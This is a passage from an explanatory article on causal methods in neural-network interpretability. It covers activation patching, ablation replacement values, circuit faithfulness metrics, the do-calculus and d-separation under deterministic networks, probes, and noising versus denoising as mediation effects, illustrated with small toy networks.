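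Joshi and colleagues instead put patching at the level of intervention, together with ablation and steering. For them, answering a counterfactual question about a particular run requires inferring the exogenous factors behind the run (abduction), making the change (action), and recomputing the output with those factors held fixed (prediction). An example of such a question is what a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have produced if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that standard patching performs only the action, because it lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require.

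A page of project documentation, *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, gives another classification. It places patching at the level of intervention, but places interchange interventions at the counterfactual level, along with causal scrubbing, a test that resamples activations wherever a circuit hypothesis implies that this should be harmless. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, so this scheme places the same operation at two levels. The scheme separates merely measuring a change from checking it against a prediction. This difference affects how strong the test is, but not which quantity the experiment measures.

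For a single forward pass, the interventional and counterfactual readings give the same number. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that a counterfactual has a fully determined answer when the observations uniquely fix the background conditions. The Eiffel Tower case meets this requirement because the prompt is the only exogenous input. The weights supply the structural model, so the researcher can record the layer 5 activation from the Colosseum prompt and rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt with that activation in place.

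*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if physical operations can produce samples from it that preserve the dependence between different outcomes for the same unit. One such operation is rerunning a network on a stored prompt, reusing the stored random draws if the text was sampled. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. The two appear to always coincide for raw activations in a deterministic forward pass.

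The levels differ again if the researcher keeps only averages. Imagine two networks in which A is normally 1 and X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first, Y := X whatever A is. In the second, Y := X when A is 1 and Y := 1 − X when A is 0. The average of Y is 1/2 in both networks, with or without do(A = 0). But the intervention changes every output in the second network and none in the first. The researcher can see this by comparing each run with its own patched version, but not by comparing the averages.

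Published claims often leave the level unclear. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One common pattern was describing a patching result with "encodes" or "the circuit". However, Joshi and colleagues inferred a claim's strength from its verbs, some of which may just be customary in the field.

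### How the replacement value changes the answer

Even when researchers agree that an experiment is a hard intervention, they still have to choose the constant that replaces the component's value. In the running example, someone could ablate A and measure the average absolute error in Y over the two inputs.

| Ablation of A | Error if both are needed | Error if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: A := 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
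| Mean: A := 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Resample: A := 0 or 1 at random | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Optimal: A := 1 if both are needed, A := 0 if either suffices | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation suggests that A is important in the "both needed" version and useless in the "either suffices" version. Mean and resample ablation suggest that it matters equally in both. Optimal ablation suggests that neither version needs A, because B carries the same information. With A fixed at 1, for example, the "both needed" output becomes ReLU(1 + B − 1) = B. Nothing in the network makes 0 the neutral value, and fixing A at 1 in both versions would reverse the zero-ablation result, with an error of 0 in the "both needed" version and 1/2 in the "either suffices" version.

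*Optimal ablation for interpretability* explains such differences by separating two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In the "both needed" version, A := 0 deletes the information A carried about X and also makes Y respond as if X were 0.

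All total ablations delete the same information, so any difference in their damage must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest expected loss, measured against the full model's predictions. No other total ablation can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants it draws, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the paper, gradient descent starting from the mean activation finds good constants but isn't guaranteed to find the best.

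The paper ablated each attention head and MLP block in turn on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If spoofing explains the difference, most of the damage measured with these common methods came from false information. The ranking of components also changed. The rank correlation with patching from matched prompts, used as the reference, was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero.

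The choice of replacement also had a large effect on whole circuits. Among circuits of 1,000 edges for this task, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with patching from matched prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The replacement also affected how good the hand-built circuit appeared. Under the other methods, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer edges and a loss 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%.

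The paper takes this as a sign that the human researchers had found the important components and that spoofing had made their circuit look worse than it was. Constants fitted separately to each circuit may also compensate for some of its faults. The toy example suggests further caution, because optimal ablation finds A dispensable in the "both needed" version even though a fault that held A at 0 would stop that network from ever producing a 1. Optimal ablation measures how well a network could do without a component's information, which is different from whether the network currently relies on the component.

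The choice can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. Meng and colleagues (2022) studied how models recall facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and then restoring activations from the clean run. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* repeated this in GPT-2-XL with a fitted constant in place of the noise, fitting it on 60% of the prompts and testing on the rest. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The effect was therefore concentrated in fewer layers with the constant than with noise.

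### Faithfulness scores under different ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any test of a circuit:

- the size of the units;
- whether to intervene on nodes, edges or whole paths;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

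They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same combination of choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87% using mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others scored below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Ablating edges at specific positions, which Miller and colleagues consider the closest match to the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%.

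The order of averaging and dividing also affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

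The scores behind the average also varied widely between prompts. Their interquartile range reached about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts, so a claim about how GPT-2 handles a particular sentence needs its own test.

Different ablations can give the same edge different scores, and both scores can be correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer, so the true algorithm is known. One such model computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which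 replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

An earlier evaluation tested three resampling-based search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer and ran all three algorithms on edges, each recovered it perfectly. They draw the same distinction for the indirect object task. Zero ablation is appropriate when a researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that mechanism's constant signal in place, so it tests only how the model selects between the names.

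## The do-calculus and why determinism limits it

Ablation and patching use Pearl's do-operator but not his do-calculus, a method for working out the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Circuit researchers have little need for such a method, and it often fails because networks are deterministic. Determinism is also why researchers can learn so little from recorded activations about what causes what inside a network.

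### The operator and the calculus

The do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Researchers use it when they have a causal graph and observational data and want to estimate a quantity such as P(y | do(x)). Each rule permits one kind of rewriting, such as replacing do(x) with an ordinary observation of x. If a series of rewritings removes every do-operator, researchers can estimate the quantity from the data.

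Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, calls a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same observational distribution also agree on that quantity. He adds that P(y | do(x)) is "readily computed from any fully specified model". A network with known weights and a known distribution of prompts is fully specified, so a researcher can find the effect of overwriting a head by overwriting it and running the network. Doctors and economists need the do-calculus because their experiments may be expensive, unethical or impossible.

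Activation patching and causal scrubbing both carry out do-operations, but neither applies any of the three rules of the do-calculus, so *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* is mistaken to write that each "implements" it. The difference affects which assumptions a result depends on. A patching result holds for the prompts and replacement values the researcher used, even if nobody has drawn a causal graph. A derivation in the do-calculus depends on a correct graph and on data in which certain combinations of values occur.

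### Reading independences from a graph

The rules rely on d-separation, a test that finds conditional independences in a causal graph. Two variables are independent given a third if someone who already knows the third can learn nothing more about one from the other.

*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013; originally 1988) explains the test with an example. Rain and a broken pipe can each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement can make John slip. Rain and slipping are related, but they become independent once we know whether the pavement is wet. Rain and the broken pipe start out independent, but if we know that the pavement is wet and that it hasn't rained, a broken pipe becomes more likely. Learning that John slipped also links rain and the pipe, because it is evidence of a wet pavement.

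In general, a path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- Some variable on the path is in Z, and at least one of the path's arrows leaves it.
- Two of the path's arrows meet head to head at some variable, called a collider, and Z contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

A set Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. In the running example, two paths connect A and B. Including X in Z blocks A ← X → B, because both arrows on that path leave X. The path A → Y ← B has a collider at Y, so it is blocked as long as Y isn't in Z. The set {X} therefore d-separates A from B.

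d-separation is sound, which means that every independence it finds holds in every distribution the graph allows. Geiger and Pearl prove that it is also complete: if it doesn't find an independence, then at least one distribution that fits the graph lacks that independence. However, that distribution may need randomness inside the system, which a network's forward pass doesn't have.

### The three rules

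Let X, Y, Z and W be disjoint sets of variables. Each rule applies if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in an altered version of the graph.

1. Adding or removing an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). The altered graph leaves out the arrows into X.
2. Exchanging an action and an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). The altered graph leaves out the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
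3. Adding or removing an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). The altered graph leaves out the arrows into X, and then the arrows into any variable in Z that isn't an ancestor of W.

Rule 1 drops an observation that provides no further information about Y. Rule 2 covers cases where observing Z and setting Z are equivalent. Removing the arrows out of Z leaves only paths that start with an arrow into Z, such as those through shared causes. If these are all blocked, any remaining association between Z and Y is Z's effect on Y. Rule 3 covers interventions that have no effect on Y. In the simplest case, with no W, removing the arrows into Z leaves only paths that start with an arrow out of Z. If these are all blocked, setting Z does not affect Y.

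Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, prove that the rules are enough to derive every effect that a causal graph and observational data can determine. The proof first appeared in 2006, and Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, give a similar one for effects within a subgroup. So if no sequence of rules removes every do-operator, the effect isn't identifiable from observational data (*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, 2019). A computer can search for such a sequence.

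Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give what is, to their knowledge, the first formal definition of completeness for a general identification problem. They confirm the classical completeness results, but show that the do-calculus is not complete for arbitrary collections of observational and interventional data. In their counterexample, the only data are the joint distributions of X and Z, X and T, and Z and W. These determine the joint distribution of W and T, but it can't be derived from them using the three rules and standard probability.

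The rules also cover only hard interventions. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) lists related systems for other cases, including σ-calculus for soft interventions and po-calculus for path-specific effects. However, a structure called a recanting witness makes some path-specific effects impossible to derive.

### A derivation that works

A small extension of the "both needed" network shows the rules at work. Add a second input F, independent of X, that is 1 on 10% of prompts. Unit A now copies X when F is 0 and reverses it when F is 1:

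- A := ReLU(X − F) + ReLU(F − X)
- B := X
- Y := ReLU(A + B − 1)

A log of 100 typical prompts would look like this:

| Number of prompts | X | F | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher has only the log and wants P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)). Of the 50 prompts where A is 1, Y is 1 on 45, so P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9. This figure overstates the effect of A because X is usually 1 when A is 1, and X also sets B to 1. X is therefore a confounder, a shared cause of A and Y.

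The back-door formula corrects for this by adjusting for suitable variables. They must not include any descendant of A, and they must block every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A. X alone is enough here. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Probability theory splits the effect by the value of X: P(y | do(a)) = Σₓ P(y | do(a), x) · P(x | do(a)).
2. Rule 2 turns P(y | do(a), x) into P(y | a, x). Without the arrows out of A, the only path from A to Y is A ← X → B → Y, and X blocks it.
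3. Rule 3 turns P(x | do(a)) into P(x). Without the arrows into A, the only path from A to X is A → Y ← B ← X, which has a collider at Y.

The result contains no do:

P(y | do(a)) = Σₓ P(y | a, x) · P(x).

In the log, Y equals X whenever A is 1, so the formula gives 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2. Running the network with A fixed at 1 gives the same answer, because Y then equals B, which is 1 half the time.

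### How determinism breaks the formula

Removing F restores the original network, in which A := X. The effect of setting A to 1 is still 1/2, but P(Y = 1 | A = 1) rises from 0.9 to 1, since A is 1 only when B is also 1. X still confounds A and Y through B, and the back-door formula can still be derived formally.

The formula now needs P(Y = 1 | A = 1, X = 0), but A is never 1 when X is 0. The estimate would be zero prompts divided by zero prompts, no matter how much data we collect. The missing combination violates positivity, the requirement that every value of the cause occurs with nonzero probability at every value of the variables adjusted for.

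No other formula would work either. In the "either suffices" version, fixing A at 1 gives Y = min(1, 1 + B) = 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 1 instead of 1/2. The two versions have the same graph and produce the same observational data but give different effects, so the effect isn't identifiable by Pearl's definition.

Positivity fails whenever the adjustment variables determine the component. In the network with F, A can still vary when X is fixed, because F varies. Adjusting for both X and F would fix A and violate positivity. Even when the necessary combination of values occurs, it may be rare. If F were 1 on 0.1% of prompts, A = 1 with X = 0 would occur about once in 2,000 prompts.

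Chen and Darwiche (2024) study this conflict in general in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*. Researchers often assume positivity, meaning that every combination of values of the observed variables has a nonzero probability. This assumption can fail when some variables are functions of others. But they also show that determinism can make an effect easier to identify. Suppose an unrecorded head H affects both A and Y. If H is a function of a recorded variable L, fixing L also fixes H, so adjusting for L removes the confounding that H causes. Adjusting for L wouldn't be enough if H also had its own randomness. The adjustment still requires some positivity, because A has to vary while L stays fixed.

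### Independences that the graph doesn't show

Many methods for learning causal graphs from data assume graph-faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The running example violates this assumption. A and X both equal B, so once we know B, learning one provides no new information about the other. A is therefore independent of X given B. The graph doesn't imply this independence, because it has an arrow from X to A, and no set of variables can d-separate two variables with an arrow between them.

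The other three arrows have the same problem. X and B are independent given A, A and Y are independent given X, and so are B and Y. A learning method that deletes the link between two variables whenever a third makes them independent would delete all four arrows and return an empty graph, even though the four variables always have the same value.

Graph-faithfulness can also fail by coincidence, as in the network with F. Changing F reverses A on every prompt, but F is 1 on 5 of the 50 prompts where A is 1 and on 5 of the 50 where A is 0, so F and A are independent. This happens only because X is 0 and 1 equally often. If X were 1 on 60% of prompts, F would be 1 on about 7% of prompts where A is 1 and about 14% of those where A is 0. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Factored space models* with two coins and a variable that records whether they differ. That variable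 is independent of the first coin only if the second coin is fair. In the original network, by contrast, A is independent of X given B whatever the distribution of X.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that, when some variables are functions of others, there is generally no graph whose d-separations match the independences exactly. In one of their examples, V is a vector, M is the mean of its entries, and Z is M plus random noise. V provides no further information about Z once we know M, and since V determines M, M provides none once we know V. If a graph's d-separations included both of these independences, they would also make Z independent of V and M together, which is false. The same problem arises if a graph includes both an activation vector and a learned feature computed from it.

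*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online essay on choosing between circuits, applies this objection to neural networks and says that determinism breaks d-separation. More exactly, determinism makes d-separation incomplete, meaning that it misses some independences. The independences it finds still hold, so the three rules still give correct equations wherever the probabilities in them are defined. Determinism doesn't affect interventions on the network, because running them doesn't require an independence test.

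### Repairs and alternatives

The classical repair for deterministic variables is D-separation (with a capital D), which Geiger, Verma and Pearl published in 1990. Geiger and Pearl gave an earlier version, called ID-separation, in 1988. *Causal Networks* (1988, republished 2013) explains that it is needed because ordinary d-separation can't extract all the information in a graph with deterministic nodes. ID-separation adds one condition to d-separation: a set also blocks a path if it determines any variable on that path. Chen and Darwiche find the variables a set determines by starting with the set, adding every deterministic variable whose parents are all in it, and repeating until nothing changes.

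In the running example, X determines A, so D-separation finds that A and Y are independent given X despite the arrow between them. It misses that A and X are independent given B. B determines X only because the equation B := X is reversible, and D-separation uses only the fact that parents determine their children. Garrabrant and colleagues state that D-separation also misses an independence in their example with the mean. Under Geiger and Pearl's definition, however, D-separation seems to find that independence, because V determines M and so blocks any path that starts at M.

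Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, builds determinism into a framework that also allows feedback. The graph has separate nodes for variables and equations, and an intervention specifies which equation to replace as well as which variable to set. The choice of equation matters for a bathtub at equilibrium, where outflow equals inflow, outflow depends on pressure, and pressure depends on depth. Fixing the depth by replacing the last equation leaves outflow equal to inflow, but fixing it at the same value by replacing the first changes the pressure and therefore the outflow. Mooij's test for independence, B-separation, supports a do-calculus that goes beyond Pearl's three rules. In a single forward pass, each activation has its own equation and nothing feeds back, so there is no ambiguity about which equation to replace. B-separation also works only from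 parents to children, so it misses the same independence as D-separation.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space model, which starts with independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats every variable as a function of them. A variable's history is, roughly, the smallest set of factors that determines it, given what we already know. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the variables are independent for every choice of distributions over the factors.

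The running example has a single factor, X. Before we observe anything, A and X both have X as their history, so they are dependent. Once we know B, A and X are constants with empty histories, so they are independent. The model captures this independence, which d-separation misses, but it loses the order of the computation. In this framework, one variable comes before another if the second variable's history includes all of the first's. X, A, B and Y all have the same history, so each comes before all the others.

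One can restore the order by building the factored space from the causal graph, with separate factors for how each variable responds to its parents. Structural independence between variables in the graph is then equivalent to d-separation, and A and X are no longer independent given B in the model. Neither version replaces an intervention, because structural independence concerns shared sources of randomness, not the result of overwriting A.

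*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* recommends two other frameworks, both from Park and colleagues. Causal spaces define effects on events and subspaces, so researchers don't have to divide the network into variables first. This could help when nobody knows the right units. The paper also recommends causal spaces for loops and continuous time, which a single forward pass doesn't have. Counterfactual spaces describe several possible worlds at once. SCMs can already express patching at the counterfactual level, as Y(x, do(M = M(x′))), but the paper considers counterfactual spaces necessary because patching combines two runs while the do-operator acts on one. Counterfactual spaces may offer a more general notation, but they wouldn't change the result of a patching experiment.

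### What the rules can still do

Rule 3 can show from the graph alone that an intervention has no effect. Within one forward pass, no head can affect an earlier layer, another head in its own layer, or an earlier token position. By rule 3, overwriting one head in any of GPT-2 small's 792 same-layer pairs leaves the other unchanged on every prompt. *The Tangled Web They Weave* makes the related point that intervening on neurons one at a time only reproduces the network's known architecture.

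Rule 3 is more informative for a proposed circuit, which omits most of the network's edges. If the circuit has no path from a component to the output, the rule implies that overwriting the component won't change the output. A researcher can test this prediction on the full network, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that fits.

The do-calculus can also carry a result over to a new set of prompts. Pearl's example is a trial in Los Angeles that measured a treatment's effect in each age group, which researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can average the same effects using New York's ages. For a network, the corresponding formula is

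P*(y | do(a)) = Σₓ P(y | do(a), x) · P*(x),

where P* refers to the new prompts. For the "either suffices" network with A fixed at 0, the formula gives the earlier figure of 0.9 when X is 1 on 90% of the new prompts, without running the network again.

The do-calculus is most useful when access to a model is limited. If a company logged a model's activations and later deleted the weights, researchers could estimate a component's effect only if the component had varied while the variables they adjusted for stayed fixed, as A does in the network with F. Chen and Darwiche show that the log can often omit a deterministic variable if it includes the variable's parents and the variable is neither the cause nor the outcome under study. But if different logs cover different combinations of components, the completeness guarantee may not apply, as Kivva and colleagues show with a counterexample.

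A user who can choose prompts but can't edit activations is in a slightly better position. Bynum and colleagues mention a branch of the theory that uses experiments on accessible variables to identify the effects of less accessible ones. In the running example, choosing prompts isn't enough, because neither setting of X produces A = 1 with X = 0.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the three rules to derive an effect between components of a trained network. Some recent work does include the rules, such as *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (2025), which lists them in an appendix.

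### Why a probe can't show that a network uses information

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, like the one for refusal described earlier. Its accuracy measures only association. If we add a unit C := X to the running example, with no arrow from C to Y, a probe on C predicts Y with 100% accuracy, just like a probe on A or B. It succeeds because X determines both C and Y. But once we remove the arrow into C, no path connects C to Y, so rule 3 gives P(y | do(c)) = P(y), and overwriting C never changes the output.

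Perfect accuracy is therefore compatible with three situations. The network may need the unit, as it needs A in the "both needed" version. It may use the unit but have a backup, as in the "either suffices" version. Or, as with C, it may not use the unit at all. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes a medical case of the same gap between association and intervention. A model of pneumonia risk classified asthma patients as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The association was real, but it would have been dangerous to assume that asthma was protective.

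Researchers therefore often use probes to find candidates and interventions to test them, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction but goes too far in describing patching as a source of "definitive causal claims", since patching results depend on the prompts and replacement values.

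Probes used to find candidates can also miss real causes. In the network with F, changing F changes A on every prompt, but a probe on A can't predict F better than the base rate of 10% because F and A are statistically independent.

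## Direct, indirect and interaction effects

Changing a prompt changes many activations at once, and any of them may carry part of the effect to the output. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate variable, called a mediator. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, and researchers now often use it to explain what activation patching measures. The theory defines two measures of the effect through a component, and the direction of the patch determines which one a researcher gets.

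### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. The total effect of changing x′ to x is the difference in output, Y(x) − Y(x′). The direct effect is the part that remains when the mediator is held fixed, which can be done in more than one way.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001) illustrates this with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect when each patient takes whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, but the controlled direct effect is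 not zero if the fixed dose is high enough.

Indirect effects were harder to define, because holding variables constant can't block a direct arrow from cause to outcome. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug. Any change in the outcome must then come from the aspirin.

This definition combines two situations that no patient can be in at once. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the treatment isn't enough to separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both treatment and control at different times. Pearl gives conditions under which ordinary data are sufficient. In the simplest case, his formula for the indirect effect through unit A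 of the running example is

E(Y | X = 0, A = 1) − E(Y | X = 0, A = 0).

Here E is an average over the data. The first average is undefined because A is never 1 when X is 0. The same failure of positivity made the back-door formula unusable. Patching avoids this problem by running the network on X = 0 with A set to 1.

"Direct" here means only that the effect doesn't pass through the chosen mediator. If the mediator is A, the direct effect of X includes everything that passes through B.

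### Reading a direct effect off the logits

McGrath and colleagues use the same terms but treat the component as the cause instead of the mediator. The total effect of replacing a component's output is the change in the logits when all later layers respond to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when the later layers keep their original outputs, so the replacement reaches the logits only through the residual stream.

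This direct effect has a simple formula. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the vectors that components add to the stream at the last position. If σ is the root mean square of their sum, G the gains of the final normalisation and W the final matrix, then

logits = (c₁ + c₂ + …)·G·W / σ.

If we replace c₁ with c₁* and hold σ and the other vectors fixed, everything else cancels, and the change is

(c₁* − c₁)·G·W / σ.

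Zero ablation sets c₁* to 0, so the logits lose exactly c₁·G·W / σ. A researcher can therefore calculate a component's direct effect from its output and the final matrix, without patching anything. With other replacement values, the result also depends on the replacement's contribution. McGrath and colleagues consider this contribution typically negligible if the replacement comes from suitable prompts.

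Holding σ fixed can greatly change a component's measured effect. Suppose the stream has two entries, all gains are 1, and the logit is the normalised first entry. One component writes (6, 0), and everything else adds up to (1, 1). The stream is then (7, 1), its root mean square σ is 5, and the logit is 7/5 = 1.4. If we set the component to zero but hold σ at 5, the logit falls by 6/5 = 1.2. If we instead let the network recompute σ, the stream is (1, 1), σ is 1 and the logit is 1, so it falls by only 0.4. The two results differ this much because one component supplies most of the stream. With many components of similar size, removing one changes σ much less.

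In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, since they act through later layers. Very late layers had only direct effects. In the layers between, total and direct effects often differed because other layers compensated for the ablated one, which is called self-repair.

### Noising and denoising

Patching can either put a component's corrupted value into a clean run (noising) or put its clean value into a corrupted run (denoising). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two are not symmetric.

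Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference in terms of mediation analysis. Write Y(x, M(x′)) for the output on the clean prompt when component M has its corrupted value, and Y(x′, M(x)) for the reverse. Together with the two unpatched runs, these outputs define four quantities:

- The pure indirect effect, which denoising measures: PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′).
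- The natural indirect effect, which noising measures: NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)).
- The pure direct effect, which is the effect of changing everything except M: PDE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′).
- The interaction effect: INT = NIE − PIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′).

The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT. It also equals NIE + PDE, so noising attributes the whole interaction to the component. The PIE and PDE are both path-specific effects, which travel only along chosen paths.

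The names vary between fields. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the PIE in this list, while *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the two versions the "pure" and "total" natural indirect effects. The convention here follows VanderWeele's *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (2013), which showed that researchers often take the sum of a pure indirect effect and an interaction as the indirect effect.

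The running example shows how much the numbers can differ. The clean input is X = 1, the corrupted input is X = 0, and the component is A. The last column is for a version of the example in which the output is the average of the two units.

| | Both needed | Either suffices | Y := (A + B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising: X = 1, do(A = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
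| Denoising: X = 0, do(A = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| PDE | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| INT | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the "both needed" version, neither A nor B can raise the output alone, so the PIE and PDE are both zero and the interaction is the whole effect. In the "either suffices" version, each can produce the whole effect alone, so the PIE and PDE add up to 2, and an interaction of −1 corrects for the double counting. Noising and denoising agree only in the averaging version.

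Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern with logic gates. If a component C computes "A and B", noising either input changes C's output, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If C computes "A or B", denoising either input restores the output, but noising only one has no effect because the other is still intact. They conclude that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Whether an activation is sufficient or necessary depends on the rest of the run. For example, A becomes necessary in the "A or B" case if B is corrupted.

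A component's position in the network also affects whether denoising finds it. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation contains the results of all the clean steps before it. Denoising may therefore identify a late cross-section of a circuit and miss everything upstream.

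In medicine, an interaction can reflect a real mechanism. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, contrast two kinds of damage. Radiation can permanently damage the gonads and cause infertility long after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect through inflammation is then entirely an interaction between reflux and inflammation. An attention head has a similar effect if its output is useful only when later heads receive other clean signals.

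### When the interaction is zero

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction depends on how curved the rest of the network's computation is. Let Ψ be the function that computes the output from the residual stream at the point where M writes to it. Changing the prompt from x′ to x changes M's contribution by a vector δ_M and everything else in the stream by δ_B. The four runs correspond to four values of the stream: z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B. These are the corners of a parallelogram, and

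INT = Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_M) + Ψ(z′).

If Ψ is affine (a linear function plus a constant) on the parallelogram, the four terms cancel and INT is zero. INT is also zero if either M or the rest of the stream doesn't change between the prompts, or if their effects are additive.

Otherwise, for smooth functions, INT = δ_Mᵀ·H·δ_B, where H is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. For example, if the stream is a single number starting at 0, Ψ(z) = z² and both changes are 1, then INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The formula gives the same result, 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, because the second derivative is 2. If both changes are only 1/2, INT falls to 1/2. In general, the size of INT is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the greatest curvature on the parallelogram.

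The running example isn't smooth, but the four-term formula still applies. We treat S = A + B as the stream, with δ_M = δ_B = 1. In the "both needed" version, Ψ(S) = ReLU(S − 1) is flat at first and then rises, which gives a positive interaction. In the "either suffices" version, Ψ(S) = min(1, S) rises and then flattens, which gives a negative one. The average is a straight line, so it gives no interaction.

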